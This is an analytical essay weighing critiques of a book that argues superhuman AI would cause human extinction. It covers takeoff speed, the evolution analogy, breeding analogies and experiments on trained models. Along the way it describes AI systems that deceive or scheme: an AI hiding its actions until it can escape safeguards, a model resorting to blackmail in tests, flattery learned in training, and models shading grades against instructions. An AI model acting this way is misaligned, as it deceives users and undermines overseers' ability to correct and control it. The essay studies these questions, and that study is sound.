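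A pass-or-fail test can make smooth progress look like a jump from never to always. If an AI attempts a 32-step attack, can't recover from mistakes, and gets each step right 90 percent of the time, it completes the attack with probability 0.9³², or about 3 percent. At 95 percent per step, this rises to 19 percent, and at 99 percent to 72 percent. This is only a simple model, since real agents can often retry a step, but it shows how a gain of a few percentage points in reliability per step can look like a new ability.

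Tests that give partial credit show a more gradual picture. "The Last Ones", an easier network that AISI built, does have 32 steps. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, but it completed 22 steps on average. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra on finding flaws in real software and hardware:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
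|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

These are large gains for one generation of models, but GPT-5.6 Sol was already solving some of the hard problems.

The sudden result is more than an artefact of scoring, because a company that loses control of its network cares only that the attack succeeded. In *Horses*, Andy Jones gives a historical example of steady progress in engines suddenly making them equivalent to horses. Steam engines improved by about 20 percent a decade for 200 years, and for the first 120 of those years this made no difference to horses. Then 90 percent of the horses in the United States disappeared between 1930 and 1950.

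So threshold effects are real, including in AI. The human case was special because humans became capable in many fields with much the same brain. METR has found similar exponential trends outside software, but with very different time horizons in different fields. This suggests AIs have been crossing thresholds one field at a time.

### Does the book need a jump?

Yudkowsky and Soares say their thesis doesn't need a fast takeoff. Collier thinks the thesis does need one and that the book never defends the idea. She notes that the introduction has only two sentences on fast takeoff, although later chapters rely on the claim that humanity "only gets one shot at the real test". She thinks this claim assumes that the first dangerous AI will be so different from earlier ones that people can learn nothing about it by studying them. She expects people to have more than one shot if progress is continuous,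 even if it is fairly fast.

Max Harms, a novelist and AI alignment researcher, replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that the argument doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. The AI in the book's own extinction story can't improve itself much until after humans have lost control. Harms compares the problem to deflecting an asteroid. People already have spacecraft and relevant knowledge, but they get only one attempt, because a miss kills everyone. Failures with weaker AIs would teach people something, but about an easier problem than the one posed by the first AI able to take over the world.

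In response, Clara Collier withdrew her strongest wording about an intelligence explosion but still held that the book's story needs a "radical discontinuity". In the story, an AI called Sable thinks for sixteen hours overnight and finds a way around its safeguards. Another commenter objected that earlier AIs in the story had similar thoughts but couldn't act on them. Collier asked why, if so, the lessons people learned from those AIs wouldn't help them contain Sable. She also expects a period with a wide range of AIs that surpass human experts but still can't take over the world, and thinks a lot will depend on what people do during it.

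Harms is right that AI could be dangerous without a jump, but Collier makes the stronger argument about certainty. Even if abilities grow smoothly, some AI will be the first capable of a takeover, and how well people are prepared for it depends on how closely it resembles the AI just before it. To claim that current methods will almost certainly fail, Yudkowsky and Soares need a reason why lessons from earlier AIs won't apply to this one. Yudkowsky offered one in his 2021 dialogue with Christiano, where he argued that an AI that can hide 95 percent of what it is doing has a reason to wait until it can hide everything before it acts. This argument doesn't require a jump in ability, but it assumes that the AI already wants something its operators would try to stop.

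Even a very large gap in ability doesn't determine what happens to the weaker side. Transformer's *Book Review* objects that Yudkowsky and Soares can't explain why humans keep monkeys around. A reader replied in the comments that human activity endangers more than half of all primate species, and that people have consistently valued timber and farmland more than monkeys. The evidence supports the reader. Fernández, Kerhoas and colleagues (2021), in *The Current Status of the World's Primates*, cite an estimate that about 60 percent of primate species are threatened with extinction, and *An overlooked hotspot*, a later paper on Cameroon's primates, cites an estimate that at least 75 percent have shrinking populations. Human restraint therefore explains little of monkeys' survival, but most primate species still exist, so the comparison supports a prediction of severe harm better than one of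 extinction.

Yudkowsky and Soares would say that horses have survived partly because human technology is limited. In *But we still have horses. Why wouldn’t AI keep us around?*, they point out that the number of horses fell by more than 80 percent from its peak around 1910, and argue that it would have fallen further if there had been artificial horses that were cheaper and more fun to ride. Some of the remaining horses are still useful, and others have owners who love them. Yudkowsky and Soares don't think humans could stay useful to a superintelligence, so in their view human survival would depend on whether it cared about humans.

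## Does human evolution show that trained AIs will want the wrong things?

Human evolution shows that selecting for one thing can produce minds that want something else. But it is poor evidence about what happens when developers look at the results, change the training and try again. Most critics of Chapter 4 make this objection, and its defenders mostly answer with arguments that don't depend on evolution.

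### From sweetness to sucralose

Chapter 4 starts with how natural selection gave people desires for things like sweet food and sex instead of a desire for fitness itself. Sucralose tastes sweet but supplies almost no energy, and contraception lets people have sex without having children. People use these inventions to satisfy desires they already had, in ways that do nothing for fitness.

The details of what humans came to want would have been hard to predict. In the parable that opens Chapter 4, two aliens, Klurl and Trapaucius, observe proto-humans a million years ago and try to work out what humans will value. The aliens could predict from the proto-humans' taste buds that humans would like fat, sugar and salt, but bear fat with honey and salt flakes fits those tastes at least as well as ice cream does. Yudkowsky and Soares use "complications" to mean the odd effects that come between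 a mind's training and what it ends up wanting.

They expect complications in AI because many different motives can produce the same good performance. In an online supplement page on why training can produce unintended goals, they imagine training an AI to paint a barn red. The AI might come to like smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks from the owner, and any of these would get the barn painted. They think flattery is a real example of an unintended motive. Training often rewarded language models for flattering users, and in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* they suggest that the models acquired something like a basic impulse to flatter, which does harm when a user is close to psychosis.

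This is still a long way from the book's conclusion, as the alignment researcher Jeremy Gillen points out. (Alignment here means getting an AI to want what its developers intend.) Gillen thinks the evolutionary analogy and the AI examples support only the first step of a longer argument:

1. The link between training and wants is complicated, and nobody understands it well.
2. Some complications are hard to spot, and some are hard to patch.
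3. Some appear only after an AI has done a lot of thinking and learning, or has reflected on itself and changed, or has built new AIs.
4. So developers can't realistically remove all the complications with anything like today's understanding.

By itself, step 1 shows only that alignment isn't trivial. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this, writing that if every complication were visible early and easy to fix, their warning would be "if any fool builds it, everyone dies". Gillen notes that Chapter 4 gives a few examples of complications that are hard to spot but doesn't support the claim that some are hard to patch.

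People sometimes ask themselves whether they have the right values. In *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a smart AI wouldn't necessarily correct its values by doing the same, because a mind has only its current preferences to judge by. People who reflect don't decide to spend their lives donating to sperm banks, because evolution didn't make them care about spreading their genes, or even want to care. An AI that wants to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall has a reason to improve its bad predictions about biology experiments, since accurate predictions help with almost any goal. But it has no similar reason to give up the cheesecakes, because wanting them is a good way to get them baked.

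This argument is sound, but an AI that really cared about people would have the same reason to keep caring. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore need to show that reflection would be bad for partly good values in particular. They give the example of curiosity, which is a rough substitute for calculating what information is worth. An AI that had a curious impulse but no fondness for it might replace it with the calculation. That could happen, but their evidence that small differences at this stage have large effects is mostly about people, including several acquaintances who trace their personal philosophy to one particular thought at about the age of six. It does not indicate how often an AI would discard something its developers cared about.

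### What developers can do that evolution couldn't

The philosopher Will MacAskill found the book disappointing, and the evolution analogy was one of his main reasons. He thinks the analogy is a bad guide to how hard alignment is, though it is fine for giving a layperson the gist of AI training or for showing that a mind in a new setting won't automatically want what its training rewarded.

His most basic objection is that AI developers will be trying to get good behaviour in unfamiliar environments, whereas evolution wasn't trying, in any meaningful sense, to produce beings that would maximise their genetic fitness in such environments. Developers can also watch an AI in a very wide range of situations, including ones chosen to bring out its worst behaviour. They can shape an individual mind in detail throughout its training, while evolution could only select among randomly varied genomes.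 Interpretability tools give them at least a partial view of what a network is computing. And they can train against a general desire to replicate or gain power, which evolution strongly rewarded.

The last of these points is more effective against a different evolutionary argument. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, has argued that AIs will themselves undergo natural selection and so acquire drives for self-preservation and dominance. *The Selfish Machine*, by Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, examines that argument. The argument in Chapter 4 depends on AIs wanting something odd and on the separate claim that power helps with almost any goal, not on AIs inheriting such drives.

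Evolution wasn't trying to do anything, but the goal inference requires only that selecting minds by some measure doesn't make them want that measure, and humans are an example of this whether or not anyone intended it. The lack of a designer does matter for correction, because nobody was there to notice that early humans liked sex more than children and adjust the next generation. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that people developing AI are in the position of natural selection, not of an engineer. MacAskill's list is a good reason to think developers are somewhere in between.

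Gillen replied that MacAskill had left out the premises the argument most depends on. In his view, the analogy is about how predictable a single training run is, while MacAskill's disanalogies are about the whole process of developing an AI. He allowed that they could be relevant to step 2, since wide testing and interpretability might help spot complications, and finer shaping and training against power-seeking might help patch them. But he thought the strange behaviour of current language models showed that today's techniques do neither very well. He also thought MacAskill hadn't engaged with step 3 at all.

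Another participant in the discussion answered that several of MacAskill's points could apply to a single training run, and that a popular book which never drew this distinction shouldn't get the benefit of it. The critic thought very few readers would confidently read the chapter as Gillen did. If the argument was about gradient descent with nobody looking at the results, Yudkowsky and Soares needed to explain how it applied to real training, where people look all the time. Gillen confirmed that by a single run he had meant training without such checks. He also admitted that he could make the book sound just as bad by picking at it in the same way. But he thought the connection to real training was easy to make, because if strange goals are hard to recognise from behaviour and fixes for them often fail in new situations, then looking and adjusting won't help developers much.

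Gillen's version is the better argument, and MacAskill's summary does leave out parts of it, but it relies much less on evolution. Nobody was trying to spot or patch complications as humans evolved, so the human case isn't evidence of how hard either is. Rob Bensinger of MIRI, who also replied to MacAskill, more or less accepts this. He says that the analogy helped researchers notice the problem, and he restates the argument without it. In his version, selecting for success tends to produce many inner drives that happen to combine into good performance. Today's AIs show signs of such drives, and developers tend to suppress the symptoms without finding the cause, so a model may behave well until, for example, a user switches to Portuguese. MacAskill replied that he still saw no case for being so confident that all the work people could do, including with the help of AIs, would be insufficient.

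### Is a larger information channel good or bad?

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that gradient descent is very different from natural selection, but in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* they argue that the difference makes humane values less likely. The human genome has about 3 billion bases. Each is one of four types, so it holds 2 bits, and the whole genome holds about 750 megabytes. The language model Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, which take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, more than a thousand times as much as the genome.

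They think this bottleneck helps explain why people care about friendship and honesty. Our ancestors did better if others saw them as good friends. A handful of genes couldn't encode complete instructions for faking friendship, and people had to look honest long before they were clever enough to know when lying was safe. The simplest solution was for evolution to produce people who really were good friends. Gradient descent can give a model an enormous number of separate conversational patterns, so it depends less on this shortcut. Just as a model can predict what drunk people say without getting drunk, it can learn to predict what a loyal friend would say without becoming one.

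*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, a reply to Chapter 4, draws the opposite conclusion from the same difference. It argues that a genome is too coarse to contain a concept like inclusive genetic fitness, so evolution could not have made people care about it. Gradient descent gives models this concept and many others, including human welfare. The essay concedes that a model can understand a concept without being motivated by it, but argues that further training can largely connect understanding to motivation. Its example is models that recognise a user's irrational belief and gently question it.

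I can't settle this from first principles.

 Both arguments are about what gradient descent could do with the extra room, and only experiments on trained models can show what it does.

### Dogs, tigers and generals

Before the book came out, Paul Christiano suggested that animal breeding is a better comparison than natural selection, because breeders choose what they select for. He thought that if people were breeding humans to be friendly and to accept correction, the humans they bred would probably stay that way across the current range of human behaviour. If the friendliest and smartest of them kept running the programme carefully, it might break down only at "a level very far beyond current human abilities". The blogger Zack Davis raised this argument with MIRI in a comment, and complained that the supplement to Chapter 4 did not answer it.

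Dogs are the obvious example. According to the breeding essay, they have smaller adrenal glands and lower resting levels of stress hormones than wolves, and a strong oxytocin response to human faces. The breeds that attack people unprompted are mostly the ones that people bred for aggression. The essay still expresses doubt that a superintelligence with a dog's psychology would be safe, because it might replace humans with owners who were better at playing with dogs.

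Duncan Sabien of MIRI, speaking for himself, replied to Davis that he thinks training controls only the traits that developers know how to test. He compares this to selection for camouflage, which let tigers become bright orange because their prey can't easily tell orange from green. Breeders also started with dogs, whose basic nature they already knew, and still ended up with pugs that can't breathe properly.

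Davis replied that this makes the outcome of training sound more arbitrary than it is. Many possible networks would fit the same training data, but gradient descent tends to find simple ones, which is a large part of why neural networks work on new examples. Developers can also specify billions of examples of what they want, which no dog breeder can do. He thinks the real difficulty is that nobody knows which examples would lead to the right behaviour in new situations. Sabien agreed that training tends towards simplicity, but didn't think the tendency was strong enough to remove the problem. Davis has the better account of how networks learn, but it doesn't make him an optimist, since the simplest motive that fits the data could still be a bad one.

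Another reply to the breeding analogy is harder to answer. A breeder can put a dog in a family home and see how it behaves. Nobody can test how an AI would behave if it could take over the world, because a real test would be too dangerous and a clever AI might see through a fake one. Bensinger compares this to a ruler who feels safe from a coup because he gives his general only one new soldier a day. However slowly the army grows, the general's behavior while he can't stage a coup isn't reliable evidence of what he'll do once he can.

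Christiano's version allows for some of this, since he expects breeding to fail eventually. The disagreement is about whether it fails before or after AIs can take over, and how much help people will have by then. Contraception doesn't help settle that, because it shows that new options can separate a desire from its original function, but not that careful selection for the right desire would have failed too.

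### Ice cream and bear fat

The bear fat example is about how precisely anyone could predict a mind's tastes. By one reader's estimate, ice cream has about five times as much sugar as honey-baked ham and twice as much fat, and fat soaked in honey has more of both than ice cream. If people preferred whatever had the most fat and sugar, shops would sell the bear fat. One reader who tried the dish found it surprisingly good. So the aliens would have predicted roughly what humans enjoy, but would have been wrong about which foods humans choose to buy.

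Preferences that are roughly right are good enough for most purposes, but they may not be for a superintelligence, which could make almost anything and would presumably choose what it liked best. Its favourite outcome might depend on details as odd as ice cream having to be frozen, and those details could determine whether the outcome included any people. But this assumes that the AI would push its preferences to an extreme, and most people don't do that with their taste for ice cream.

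Quintin Pope thinks people come to like ice cream by eating it, finding it rewarding and learning to want more, so the taste doesn't need to be explained as a failure of training. They learn this in a world that already has ice cream, rather than finishing their training in an ancestral environment and encountering ice cream afterward. By this account, an AI would develop a comparable taste only if its training rewarded it for something comparable, and developers decide what to reward.

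Pope is right about the learning, but the problem mostly shifts to the reward system. Evolution built ours, and it still responds to sucralose as if it were sugar. Developers have the advantage that they can change the rewards they use, but those rewards still only roughly match what they want. When they reward a model for pleasing users, flattery earns the reward much as sucralose triggers the response to sugar, and the model learns to flatter through ordinary training.

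Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky in 2008, argues in his review of the book, *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, that the argument would also count against any change in our descendants. Human values change in ways that nobody planned too, and future humans may be much more powerful than we are. He suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares consider such changes minor because they think culture matters little compared with DNA. They could reply that future humans will still have human brains, and so will probably keep caring about love and other people. This is a reasonable answer, but it depends on how much values change, and we can't learn from human evolution how far the values of an AI that learned from human writing will differ from ours.

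### Evidence from trained models

The AI company Mechanize complains in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the book relies on parables and analogies instead of evidence. That is too harsh, because Yudkowsky and Soares do discuss real models. In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, they say that modern AIs are helpful to most users most of the time, and that the way to find out what an AI really wants is to look at unusual cases. They cite Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which resorted to blackmail and scheming in some of these cases.

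In the most relevant experiments, researchers change a model's training slightly and look for effects elsewhere. Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed the AI researcher Owain Evans about his team's work, describes one in which they trained a model to put security holes into people's code. The model learned to do this, but it also began to behave like someone with a generally malicious outlook. When OpenAI repeated the study, its model wrote in its visible reasoning that it needed to adopt a "bad boy persona". In another experiment, Evans's team trained a model on 90 facts about a person, such as a favourite composer. The facts matched Adolf Hitler, and the model began to identify as him. A thorough safety check of the training data could easily have missed this, because each fact was harmless on its own.

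This is better evidence for the goal inference than anything about apes, because it comes from gradient descent. It shows that training can change a model's behaviour broadly in ways that developers didn't ask for and might not foresee. It also supports step 2 of Gillen's argument, at least the claim that complications are hard to spot. But the models took on recognisable human characters rather than alien ones, which fits Clara Collier's view that AIs absorb human ways of thinking from human writing. A model that acts like a human villain is still dangerous, but people can understand and test for that behaviour.

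Researchers have also found ways to reduce such effects. The breeding essay mentions inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that they want the bad behaviour in that exercise, so the model has less reason to learn that it is a bad character in general. The essay adds that humans don't usually swing so wildly in personality after a few rewards, so neither human learning nor dog breeding would have led anyone to expect this problem or its remedy.

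A reviewer for the newsletter Changing Lanes describes an Anthropic experiment that looked for preferences a task hadn't called for. Models graded transcripts after being told that a negative grade would get the transcript's author punished, and they gave positive grades about 74 percent of the time. When they were told that a positive grade would lead to punishment, the figure fell to 3 percent, although they had no memory of the earlier round. The reviewer thinks the book never establishes that a capable AI must come to want things, but offers this result as a sign that AIs might be starting to. If so, the models wanted to spare someone from punishment. Nobody had asked them to, and it made them worse at grading, but it is not a bizarre thing to want.
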